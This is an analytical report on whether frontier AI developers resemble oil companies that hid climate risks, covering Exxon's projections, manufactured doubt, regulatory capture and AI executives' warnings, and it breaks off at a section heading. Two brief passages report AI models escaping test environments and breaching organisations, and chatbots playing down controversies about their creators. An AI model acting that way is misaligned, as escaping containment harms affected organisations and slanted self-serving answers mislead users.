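# Are frontier AI developers repeating what oil companies did about climate change?

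## What oil companies knew about global warming and what they told the public

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or SpaceX's AI division. The heads of several of these companies have said publicly that the technology could end in human extinction. Extinction is a form of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Some critics accuse the developers of behaving as oil companies did over climate change, by privately expecting serious harm from their product while publicly denying it and using that denial to resist regulation. This report calls that accusation the foreknowledge charge. Its proponents cite the industry's opposition to SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk from large AI models, which the legislature passed in 2024 and the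 governor vetoed. Other critics make the opposite accusation, that the companies talk up the risk of extinction to win investment, distract from present harms or shut out competitors.

The science of global warming was mostly public, and the oil companies' own scientists disagreed about it for a time. Some of them published their work. The popular account, in which Exxon discovered global warming, hid it and lied, is therefore too simple. But the companies later engaged in manufactured doubt, which means publicly exaggerating scientific uncertainty about a product's harm in order to delay regulation. The evidence comes largely from company papers that journalists, archivists and congressional investigators have brought to light since 2015. Dozens of American cities, counties and states have since sued over what those papers contain.

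### The 1968 report to the American Petroleum Institute

In 1968 Elmer Robinson and R.C. Robbins wrote *Sources, abundance, and fate of gaseous atmospheric pollutants* for the American Petroleum Institute, the main trade association of the US oil and gas industry. They worked at the Stanford Research Institute, which had long been the industry's chief consultant on smog. Their report reviewed six pollutants, including carbon dioxide, which regulators did not then count as a pollutant. They wrote, "Significant temperature changes are almost certain to occur by the year 2000," and said the damage to the environment could be severe. They thought scientists already understood fairly well why carbon dioxide was building up, but that the field lacked work on systems to control the emissions.

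Robinson and Robbins described their pages on carbon dioxide as "only a brief review of the current state of thinking". According to *CO2's Role in Global Warming Has Been on the Oil Industry's Radar* (Inside Climate News), they drew mostly on a paper that leading climate scientists had written for President Johnson's science advisers in 1965. They also noted that dust and soot might cool the planet enough to cancel the warming, though on balance they found the prospect one of "serious concern". The report is good evidence that the industry's own consultants had plainly told it the mainstream view of the time, but weak evidence that the industry had secret knowledge.

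The Institute then asked for a closer look at carbon dioxide. In a 1969 supplement, Robinson and Robbins projected a concentration of 370 parts per million by 2000 and a temperature rise of about 0.5°C. The Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group that found the document, notes that both figures were very close to what happened, and that the supplement emphasized the uncertainties far more in its summary than in its body. Public statements also became more cautious about warming. At the 1971 World Petroleum Congress in Moscow, Robinson said that the case for a significantly warmer atmosphere and melting ice caps did not seem justified. A year later the National Petroleum Council, an advisory body that included many oil executives, told the government that nobody could determine before 2000 whether temperatures were rising significantly.

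### How Exxon's projections compare with the warming that followed

Exxon began climate research in 1978. According to Inside Climate News, its researchers hoped to learn what global warming meant for the business and to earn the company a say when governments moved to limit emissions. For decades nobody checked how accurate the resulting forecasts were, until *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) evaluated the projections in the company's old graphs the way scientists evaluate those of any other climate model.

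They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists. They could use 12 of these, which gave both a series of future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels (or other influences) assumed to drive them. Seven were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were published papers from 1985 to 2003. Some gave high and low scenarios as well as a central one, so there were 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners. The other four came from outside research that company scientists had reproduced in their reports.

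Supran and colleagues digitised each graph and laid it over observed temperatures, averaged from five historical records. They fitted one straight line to the projection and another to the observations, from the year the document appeared to 2019 or the end of the projection, and used the slopes to calculate warming per decade. On average, the company's scientists had projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

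Comparing slopes has a weakness. A scientist may understand the climate perfectly and still get the temperature wrong, because the world burned more or less coal than expected. A further comparison corrects for this by asking how much warming each model produced for a given push. The push is called radiative forcing, the extra heat (in watts per square metre) that added carbon dioxide traps, and a standard formula gives it:

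ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C / C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide and C is the later concentration. If carbon dioxide doubles, the formula gives about 3.7. The researchers multiplied the slope of temperature against forcing by 3.7 to get the warming that a projection implies for a doubling. They did the same with observed temperatures, using published estimates of the total human influence, and compared the two results.

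A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval of the difference between them included zero. Of the 16 projections, 10 (63%) were consistent on warming per decade and 12 (75%) on warming per unit of forcing. Counting each graph or table once, instead of each scenario, gives 10 of 12 (83%) and 9 of 12 (75%), respectively. The often-quoted range of "63 to 83%" comes from these counts. People sometimes mistake it for a skill score, which is a different measure.

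A skill score compares a projection's error with the error of a simple baseline forecast, here the forecast that temperature would not change. A perfect projection scores 100%, one that is no more accurate than the baseline scores zero, and one that is less accurate scores below zero. A score of 67% means that the projection's error was roughly a third of the baseline's.

| | All 16 projections in company documents | The 12 from the company's own models | 18 academic and government models |
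|---|---|---|---|
| Average warming per decade | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | – | 0.19 ± 0.03°C |
| Average skill, warming over time | 67% | 72% | 69% |
| Average skill, warming per unit of forcing | 67% | 75% | 69% |

The two measures can give different results for the same graph. In 1982 Exxon staff circulated a briefing, marked as proprietary, among managers. Its projection scored 82% for skill but narrowly failed the consistency test. It had no error bars, so even a small miss could make it fail. The earliest projection, from 1977, predicted far too much warming. Measured against forcing, it scored minus 49% for skill, which is worse than assuming no warming. For comparison, the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen showed Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% for skill on warming over time.

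Supran and Oreskes are not neutral. Both have briefed lawyers in climate cases, and Oreskes was once a paid consultant to a firm that has sued ExxonMobil. The paper discloses these ties. But its method is standard, and the digitised data and code are online so that others can check the results. I think the paper's scope is a bigger limit if it is treated as a full account. It scores forecasts of average temperature, which are easier to make than forecasts of damage, and covers little about how much damage the company expected.

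Even so, it is hard to dispute the central finding that Exxon's scientists knew about as much about global warming as academic and government scientists did, and that they told their managers what they knew.

### The Institute's booklet and the Laurmann briefing

In August 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published *Two Energy Futures*, a policy booklet arguing for a large expansion of coal and synthetic fuels. *Early oil industry disinformation on global warming* (Franta, 2021) compares the booklet's passage on climate with the sources it cited. The Institute acknowledged that "some scientists believe" carbon dioxide could raise temperatures worldwide, but said that others were "more sanguine", and named the astronomer Carl Sagan as one who saw a cooling effect counteracting the warming.

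The claim was more reassuring than the *Science* article behind it, in which Sagan and two co-authors estimated that people had cooled the planet by about 1°C over thousands of years by clearing forests and turning land to desert. Another degree of cooling might follow by 2100, but only if nearly all the Earth's land changed in the same ways, and even then it would offset only part of the warming. The Institute also quoted a statement from the World Coal Study, which had support from fossil fuel companies, that current knowledge did not justify delaying the expansion of coal.

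Six months earlier, on 29 February 1980, a task force that the American Petroleum Institute had set up to follow climate science met at LaGuardia Airport in New York. The Institute's *CO2 and Climate Task Force (AQ-9) Minutes of Meeting* (1980) lists six attendees, including employees of Exxon, Texaco, Standard Oil of Ohio and the Institute. John Laurmann, a Stanford engineer, gave them a technical briefing with a slide of likely impacts: a 1°C rise by 2005 would be "barely noticeable", a 2.5°C rise by 2038 would have "major economic consequences", and a 5°C rise by 2067 would have "globally catastrophic effects".

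Laurmann qualified his forecast. He called the error in climate modelling very large and put the chance of the 2.5°C rise arriving as early as 2005 at one in ten. He based his dates on carbon dioxide emissions growing by 3% a year, and suggested in his outline for the meeting that growth of 2% or less in fossil fuel use would ease the immediate problem considerably. He also left open how heavily to discount harms fifty years away. But he warned that a new energy source takes decades to spread through the world economy, and he thought this left no leeway for delay.

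An honest booklet could therefore have expressed plenty of doubt, but it would not have presented Sagan as an optimist, or promised that a vast increase in synthetic fuel would do "no significant damage to the environment" without mentioning the risks Laurmann had described. Franta, who has worked as a consulting expert in climate litigation, calls the booklet disinformation. That label fits its treatment of Sagan. However, Franta does not identify who wrote the passage, and it is unknown whether that person had seen Laurmann's slides. The evidence shows that someone in the organisation knew about the risks, which is a weaker finding than that the writer knew the truth and wrote the opposite.

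### The turn to uncertainty after 1988

The task force lasted until at least 1983. Its former director, James Nelson, told Inside Climate News that the Institute then moved its environmental staff into the political department, with the lobbyists, because companies feared overregulation (*Exxon's Oil Industry Peers Knew About Climate Dangers in the 1970s, Too*). He did not mean this as a criticism.

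The larger change came after June 1988, when Hansen told Congress that he was 99% confident human-caused warming had begun. *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget* (Supran, 2024) collects internal industry documents from the following years. An Exxon employee called Hansen's testimony a "critical event" and noted "the inevitable call for action". A 1988 memo set out Exxon's position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. A 1991 strategy from the coal and electricity industries aimed to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". In 1998, after governments agreed to cut emissions under the Kyoto Protocol, a group that included Exxon, Chevron and the Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens and the media recognising "uncertainties in climate science".

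Executives said much the same in public, although the company's own research had directly addressed several of their points. In eleven documents written between 1979 and 1985, Exxon scientists estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years. In 1995, the UN's climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect. Yet in a 2004 newspaper advertisement, ExxonMobil maintained that scientific uncertainties still limited any objective judgement of the human role. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said nobody really knew how the climate at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from the climate at 450, because the models were not good enough. Supran and colleagues point out that Exxon had projected in 1982 that it would be 1.3°C warmer at the higher level.

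In an earlier study of a larger body of text, Supran and Oreskes compared internal reports and scientific papers with the paid, editorial-style advertisements that ran in *The New York Times* between 1989 and 2004. The advertisements overwhelmingly expressed doubt that climate change was real, human-caused, serious or solvable, while most of the reports and papers acknowledged it. Exxon and Mobil merged only in 1999, so an earlier Mobil advertisement that conflicts with Exxon's research does not show one company contradicting itself. But Mobil had scientists on the Institute's task force, and the merged company went on expressing doubt for more than a decade, so the companies' earlier separation shifts some of the blame but removes little of it.

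Cigarette makers ran the same kind of campaign. After learning that smoking caused disease, they insisted for decades that the question was still open. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. Supran told the Senate that the oil industry took over the tobacco companies' strategy, rhetoric and some of their personnel, and he notes that front groups with tobacco money helped to draw up the 1998 plan. In 1999 a Shell employee said that the company "didn't want to fall into the same trap as the tobacco companies". Carroll Muffett, then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, has argued in Truthout that the borrowing went the other way, since oil companies were contesting the science of smog well before tobacco companies refined the method. The order matters little for a comparison with AI, because oil and tobacco companies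 both exploited the fact that science always leaves some questions open and a regulator can always wait for one more answer.

### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil rejects this account. Its spokesman Todd Spitler told Fortune (2023) that critics had misrepresented the company by "recasting well intended, internal policy debates as an attempted company disinformation campaign". Spitler said the company's understanding developed along with that of the wider scientific community, and that its research produced more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed. He also cited its support for "effective policy solutions", a term oil companies usually use to include a carbon tax. Michigan Public (2023) reported that ExxonMobil sent its statement before the 2023 paper came out and had not addressed the paper's specific findings.

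Part of the reply is right. The company's forecasts matched those of independent scientists, as one would expect if both were learning together, and it published in journals, which a firm bent on secrecy would not do. The internal debates were also real, so not every memo from that period is a confession. In 1979 Raymond Campion, an Exxon scientist on the Institute's task force, advised colleagues not to give carbon dioxide a high priority. Campion expected a forthcoming report from a scientific conference to find no catastrophic hazard over the next hundred years, but the report turned out to be much gloomier. Nelson recalled that many task force members doubted human emissions could change the atmosphere much.

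The charge against the company rests on what it told the public, including in newspaper advertisements and a chief executive's television interview, while Spitler's statement concerns what its staff told each other in internal policy debates. If anything, the company's position is worse because its scientists published their results, which left executives no excuse for calling the models worthless. Its press officers also thought the reporting had more basis than they admitted. In 2015, while ExxonMobil was publicly attacking the first news stories about its research, one internal message read "we actually don't dispute much of what these stories report". Congressional Democrats later released the message, as Inside Climate News reported in *Exxon Criticized ICN Stories Publicly, But Privately, Didn't Dispute The Findings*.

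### A four-part test

The oil case is damning because four things hold in it together. Anyone who wants to say that AI developers are repeating it would have to show the same four:

1. People inside the company expected serious harm from its product, and those in charge knew of the expectation.
2. The company told the public something that contradicted it.
3. The company used the contradiction against regulation.
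4. Regulation came later, or came weaker, as a result.

Private knowledge, in this sense, can include views that are publicly known. Exxon's scientists held much the same view as university scientists and published some of it. The knowledge can also turn out to be wrong. Executives who believed their scientists and told the public otherwise would have misled the public even if the world had warmed as fast as the excessively high 1977 projection implied, or had barely warmed at all. The accuracy of the later forecasts makes it harder for Exxon to claim it was honestly confused, and the 2023 scores are useful as evidence mainly for this reason.

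A company that admits a danger but opposes a particular law because it is costly or badly drafted has not publicly contradicted what it knows. Oil companies made that sort of argument too. A 1989 Exxon memo recommended more emphasis on "costs/political realities", and the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group to which several oil companies and the Institute belonged, warned of lost jobs and higher energy prices. Some of the cost estimates were bad, according to Supran's testimony, but arguing about cost is ordinary lobbying. The oil case is different because the companies also disputed facts that their own scientists had accepted.

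The companies' effort to prevent regulation by encouraging doubt is unusually well documented, because they wrote it down. In the 1998 plan, the Institute and its partners made the defeat of the Kyoto Protocol a condition of success, which they planned to achieve by making the public uncertain about the science.

Delay is the hardest of the four to prove. The best single piece of evidence is a State Department briefing memorandum from June 2001, reported by Inside Climate News, in which an official thanked the Global Climate Coalition because President Bush had "rejected the Kyoto Protocol in part, based on input from you". The coalition shut down the next year, and Grist quotes it as declaring that the industry's voice had "served its purpose". Both statements may overstate the coalition's influence, since officials readily thank lobbyists and lobbyists like to claim success. The memorandum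 also doesn't specify which input mattered, and the coalition had argued about jobs and national sovereignty as well as science. It shows that the industry helped defeat the treaty, but how much manufactured doubt contributed is a matter of judgement.

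## The case that AI developers are behaving like oil companies

In 2018, Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, saw "a lot of parallels" between the debates about AI and global warming. Baum wrote in the institute's *October Newsletter* that both concerned possible global catastrophes driven largely by highly profitable industries, but that researchers had studied the climate debate in great detail and the AI debate hardly at all.

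In research that autumn, Baum sorted doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by their purpose. Intellectual scepticism aims to understand the question better, while politicised scepticism has some other aim, such as keeping regulators away or protecting research funding. The two are often hard to tell apart because one person can have both motives.

The tobacco companies' campaign was politicised scepticism in this sense, and Baum asked whether AI companies would do the same. Using ExxonMobil as a model, Baum suggested that an AI company could employ researchers who took superintelligence seriously while its press office dismissed it.

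### Which of Baum's conditions now hold

Baum reads history as showing that companies spread doubt when they have profits to protect from regulation. In 2018 it was unclear how profitable advanced AI would be, and few governments were threatening to regulate it. Baum's condition now clearly holds. The largest technology companies have reorganised themselves around AI, the European Union has passed its AI Act, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that American state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone.

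Baum also considered who would decide whether a company ran a campaign of doubt. A survey of 600 technology entrepreneurs had found that they mostly held liberal views but opposed government regulation. However, the founders of Facebook and of Alphabet, Google's parent company, controlled most of the votes at their firms, so they could refuse if other shareholders wanted such a campaign. This was a weak safeguard, though, because leaders at both companies had already voiced scepticism about superintelligence.

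If AI companies tried the strategy, Baum expected it to work better than it had for tobacco or oil, partly because the people who know most about AI are the people who build it. Outside scientists assess the harm from cigarettes and fossil fuels, whereas with AI it is as if the agronomists who grow tobacco were also studying whether it causes cancer. That is still largely true. Bommasani and colleagues write that developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks.

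Companies could also quote sincere doubters without having to pay them. Many computer scientists are wary of talk of superintelligence because AI has gone through several slumps, when grand predictions failed and funding dried up. Experts still disagree about how likely the worst harms are.

Baum doubted that they would ever agree as climate scientists do, because the case for warming rests on fairly simple physics and nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. The extreme outcomes are still disputed, but some of the uncertainty about lesser dangers has gone. By August 2026, AI models had escaped their test environments and breached several organisations, as Crellin (2026) reported in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, an article for the German broadcaster DW.

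Finally, Baum pointed out that companies such as Facebook, Google and Microsoft run the channels through which people learn about the world, which no oil company ever did. Chatbots are now another such channel. According to *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than controversies about others. The companies may not have asked for this, and playing down a company's scandals is different from playing down the dangers of its technology. Still, a company that wanted to shape opinion about AI risk would have the means to do so.

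Most of the conditions hold, but a campaign of doubt on the oil industry's scale is much harder to find. In 2018 Baum saw only hints of one. Superintelligence sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and only two of 45 projects to build AI with general intelligence dismissed concerns about its risks. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning that the world had "a limited window" to strengthen its defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. ExxonMobil's advertisements, by contrast, played down the risks of its own product.

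Baum also allowed that companies might voice concern about superintelligence to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their love of nature. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because alarm and denial would both fit it. Only evidence of the companies' intentions could distinguish an honest warning from a tactical one.

### What Oreskes and Hinton have said

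Naomi Oreskes, co-author of the studies of Exxon's forecasts and advertisements, has been more cautious about AI than some of the people who cite her. She discussed it in March 2025 in *Weaponizing Uncertainty*, an episode of Your Undivided Attention, a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry. She said doubt had worked so well for oil companies and their allies because scientists could not deny that some uncertainty remained, and many welcomed the calls for more research. Scientists who agreed to a public debate had already lost, she argued, because the debate itself suggested that the question was open.

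One of the hosts, Tristan Harris, then gave an example from AI. He said that after employees left OpenAI and voiced concerns about safety, the company answered that it believed in a "science-based approach" to AI risk, which made its critics sound worried about science fiction. Oreskes replied that such phrases made her nervous because they could be "an excuse to push off regulations". But she did not accuse OpenAI of this, saying she would need to know who was speaking and what they meant.

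Oreskes was firmer about lobbying, and called the way parts of the AI industry were resisting regulation "really scary and really bad". She compared it to the chemical industry's fight against disclosure and regulation of PFAS, persistent chemicals that she said DuPont knew long ago were potentially harmful and getting everywhere. AI developers would be in DuPont's position only if they were hiding something similar, and Oreskes did not say that they were.

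She also argued that businesses have spent a century predicting that regulation would ruin them, and gave the example of carmakers who said that seat belt laws would destroy them. The Center for Humane Technology later noted on the episode's page that it could not verify this wording, though it was consistent with the industry's opposition to those laws. Her broader point is a reason to discount AI companies' forecasts of what regulation will cost, but forecasting high costs is not the same as denying danger.

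Her best argument is about what to do while the science is unsettled. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, set dates for reviewing the evidence so governments could tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more. If AI law can work the same way, then "we don't know enough yet" is a better reason to write flexible rules than to write none, whether or not the person saying it is sincere.

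Geoffrey Hinton has come closer to saying outright that AI companies know more about the risks than they admit. He shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and worked at Google for about a decade. In *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, a July 2025 episode of the podcast One Decision, the interviewer asked him what AI companies knew that the public did not. He answered that a lot of people in big companies understood the risks well, and that he thought many of them were "downplaying the risks publicly". He named one person, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, as understanding the risks and wanting to do something about them.

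If Hinton is right, people inside the companies think the danger is greater than they say. He knows the field and many of the people in it, so his opinion deserves some weight. But it is a well-informed impression, and he had left Google two years earlier. He gave no example of a statement that its speaker did not believe, named nobody who had made one, and did not answer the interviewer's question about hidden knowledge.

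Hinton said he left Google because he was 75 and could no longer program well, although he timed his departure so that he could speak about the risks at a particular meeting. He called the press's story of an honest scientist who had to leave to tell the truth a myth. His manager had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked. He declined because he thought that anyone who takes a company's money will end up censoring themselves. This would explain how a company could play down a danger without anyone ordering it. It would also mean that a search for an AI equivalent of the oil industry's 1998 plan might find nothing even if AI developers were behaving like oil companies.

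Hinton said that technology companies claim to favour regulation until somebody shows them a particular rule, though he granted that they are right to say regulation slows innovation. He also compared AI companies to oil companies, saying that politicians needed public pressure over climate change before they could stand up to oil companies, and need it now to stand up to AI companies. This comparison is about political power and would hold even if every AI company were perfectly candid.

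### Control over research and image

Critics also say the two industries have managed research and their public image in similar ways. Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Tech Futures*, cites the Smoke and Fumes Committee, through which oil companies ran joint research within the American Petroleum Institute from the 1940s. The closest AI parallel is at Google, which set up a review process for research on "sensitive topics" in 2020. A senior manager told staff to "take great care to strike a positive tone". According to Kherroubi Garcia, the company then fired the researcher Timnit Gebru for defending a paper on the dangers of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

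The parallel extends to film. Shell and BP made films about oil prospecting and later about the environment, and Google is now a partner in a $3.5 million competition for optimistic science fiction.

The films are weak evidence. The instruction about tone is more serious, because it is an internal message about how to present research. Kherroubi Garcia writes that oil companies kept what they learned to themselves, but Exxon published some of its findings. If Google's reviewers held back findings about danger, Google would have behaved worse than Exxon in that respect. But telling researchers to sound positive does not amount to telling them to suppress a result.

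Bommasani and colleagues drew on the history of oil without accusing AI companies of repeating it. In a report that California's governor requested in the month he vetoed SB 1047, they used tobacco and energy companies as case studies, and argued that independent checks on the energy industry's internal forecasts could have helped governments make better decisions. But they said explicitly that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies shared those industries' motives. They noted that many AI developers had called for transparency and published safety frameworks, which set out what model capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. They added that it was not yet clear whether the companies' conduct would match what they had said.

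Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they have money at stake. Those two facts are enough to make the case for rules on disclosure and outside testing, so people who want those rules do not have to prove that anyone has lied.

### A count of regulatory capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines regulatory capture, a broader subject than doubt about risk. Capture is the process by which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories about AI regulation. The team used the notes from these meetings and earlier research, including work on the tobacco, oil and drug industries, to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories.

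| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings with regulators, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials taking industry jobs (or the reverse), officials owning a stake in a company they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through a consortium, organising small firms to oppose a policy |
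| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding laws, misinterpreting them, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Hyping technologies, undermining risks, funding research, posing as a guardian of ethics |

The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from 100 that colleagues had shared in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The first period also included the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. A Google News search covering these periods returned 24,629 results. The researchers kept only the Reuters stories, narrowed them to 181 by title, and sampled the 75 from those.

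The articles contained 249 instances of these mechanisms, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common categories were influence over public discourse and elusion of law. The instances of elusion of law mostly concerned antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour rules. Reuters articles from the first two periods averaged about two mechanisms each, and those from early 2025 about three.

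The team also recorded the arguments used to justify capture, and found at least one in 49 of the articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all articles. Complaints about red tape came next, at 15%, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as the need to win an "AI race". Arguments about competitiveness appeared in 12%.

Birhane and colleagues conclude that many of AI companies' strategies resemble those that tobacco, drug and oil companies used before them. Fossil fuel companies have sponsored universities, sat on academic boards and advised on courses. AI companies pay for doctoral programmes and employ academics who still publish under their university's name. Drug companies built close relationships with the agencies that approve their products and funded patient groups, while tobacco companies manipulated information and backed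 weaker laws to prevent stronger ones.

### How much the count can prove

Some of the resemblance comes from the method. The researchers built their list partly from studies of tobacco, oil and drug companies, so an industry that scores highly on it will look like those industries. They did not apply the list to news about any other business. Airlines and farmers also lobby, donate to politicians and complain about red tape, so the study cannot show whether AI companies do these things unusually often.

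The choice of articles matters too. The researchers say they deliberately drew the forum articles from a pool of stories about regulation and capture, so it is no surprise that all 25 contained some capture. They found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but in only 3% of the Reuters ones. The Reuters sample is the better guide, though the team had also selected those stories as relevant to AI regulation. The University of Edinburgh's news release, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, says all 100 stories came from around the global AI events, but only the Reuters articles did.

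The labels were hard to apply consistently. Two members of the team read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. They agreed on at least one mechanism for another 44 and on none for the remaining 35. Exact matches are hard to achieve with 27 options and several allowed per article, but having nothing in common on about a third of the articles suggests that the categories are blurry or that identifying capture is partly subjective. The pairs then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label on which they could not agree. For example, one reader had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence start-up as economic coercion of a government, and the team removed that label. This is a recognised method, but another team might well have reached a total far from 249.

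The researchers do not claim to measure how much capture takes place, and they do not claim that any mechanism changed a law. Their list counts failed attempts, such as unsuccessful lobbying, the same as successful ones. The university's release opens with the stronger claim that AI companies "influence policy and regulation" with techniques like those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. But it also quotes a team member who says they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and the disenfranchisement of citizens.

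The list counts both "hyping technologies" and "undermining risks" as capture, which is its most awkward feature for the comparison with oil. Hyping means promoting what a technology can do on speculation rather than evidence, and undermining means hiding or minimising its harms. An executive who says that AI poses no serious danger could therefore add to the total. So could one who warns that it may soon be powerful enough to end humanity, if the reader thinks the warning exaggerates what the technology can do. The second executive would fit the hype charge, which is that companies talk of extinction to make their products look powerful or to draw attention from present harms. Because the total includes both kinds of statement, it cannot show whether the charge of hype or the charge of minimising risks is right. The researchers did not design the study to settle that question, and a company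 could exaggerate its product's powers while playing down the harm it already does.

The team sorted the arguments it recorded from companies and their allies into 11 groups, none of which consists of claims that AI is safe or that the evidence of harm is too uncertain. The companies and their allies argue that rules are costly, badly timed or inconsistent, or that lawmakers do not understand the technology. Oil companies made similar arguments while also attacking the science. The study's list does cover denial, under "undermining risks", but the most common justifications are the ordinary arguments of a business that does not want to be regulated.

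### How the charge fares on the four-part test

The strongest evidence for the comparison is AI developers' resistance to regulation. Besides the lobbying described in the news articles, AI companies and their investors have pledged large sums to election campaigns. JB Branch of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen responded to the companies' August 2026 letter on cyberattacks by accusing them of fighting regulation "tooth and nail" and then crying for help. In Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*, Branch argues that a threat serious enough to require urgent government action also requires binding rules for the companies that create it.

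That is a reasonable demand, but the inconsistency Branch describes, between the companies' lobbying and their public warnings, is different from Exxon's. The third part of the test is whether a company used a false account of the danger to fight regulation, and opposing regulation does not by itself show that it did.

The case relies mainly on Hinton for evidence that AI developers privately knew of a danger and publicly contradicted what they knew. Former employees and the companies' own risk assessments could provide better evidence, but the private knowledge and the public statements would have to concern the same danger. A company that is frank about one danger and evasive about another has not contradicted itself. Baum wrote about superintelligence, the August letter is about cyberattacks, and much of the law-breaking that Birhane and colleagues recorded involves copyright or privacy.

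Birhane and colleagues list several places where AI regulation has been weakened or delayed. An EU code of practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights became optional. Britain delayed its AI bill, and German officials discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. Industry helped draft the EU code, so it plausibly influenced the result. But governments also want investment and fear falling behind other countries, and they might have made the same choices with less prompting from industry. None of these examples is supported by a document like the State Department memorandum about the Kyoto Protocol.

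## The case that the comparison with oil companies fails

In 2015, ExxonMobil's chief executive complained that climate models were not good enough. That same year, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in a second post he argued that governments should regulate it. He co-founded OpenAI that December.

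Oil executives did not talk about oil this way. On the face of it, people who announce a danger have not concealed it, so the foreknowledge charge looks weakest on public contradiction, the second part of the four-part test.

### Public warnings from 2015 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

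In November 2025, Amodei himself told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI companies could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which "knew there were dangers" and did not talk about them. He also said in the interview, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push up unemployment within five years.

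The warnings became more frequent in 2026. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on a 38-page essay in which Amodei described a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well. He still thought a slowdown was unworkable then, because authoritarian countries would not stop. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that by June Anthropic was suggesting the world might benefit from slower development, if its global peers agreed to it and someone could enforce the agreement. The company had filed confidentially to go public only days before. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the very slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

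In July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Reece (2026) quotes its central claim, that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. On 27 August the companies themselves published an open letter about AI-enabled cyberattacks. By early September Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had written that no company had solved alignment (making models act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, took this as a sign that the industry was coming to agree on a slowdown.

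Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, said they agreed (Isaac, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, 2026). The essay and their statements came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

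The oil industry has no equivalent record of chief executives giving the warnings themselves. Altman's first warning also came before OpenAI existed, so it is harder to explain as marketing than later warnings are.

The record of warnings also counts against the companies, though, because it is strong evidence for the first part of the test, that those in charge expected serious harm. The non-profits that sued five developers in November 2026 quote the leaders' own words against them. The warnings also can't show that the same people never said something more reassuring to a different audience. Checking this would require comparing a company's internal papers with what it told customers, investors and legislators, as Supran and Oreskes did with Exxon's reports and advertisements. A contradiction is most likely to appear in what a company said when a particular bill was close to passing, since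 the oil industry voiced its doubts most loudly when governments were close to acting.

### Warning of a danger without accepting a limit

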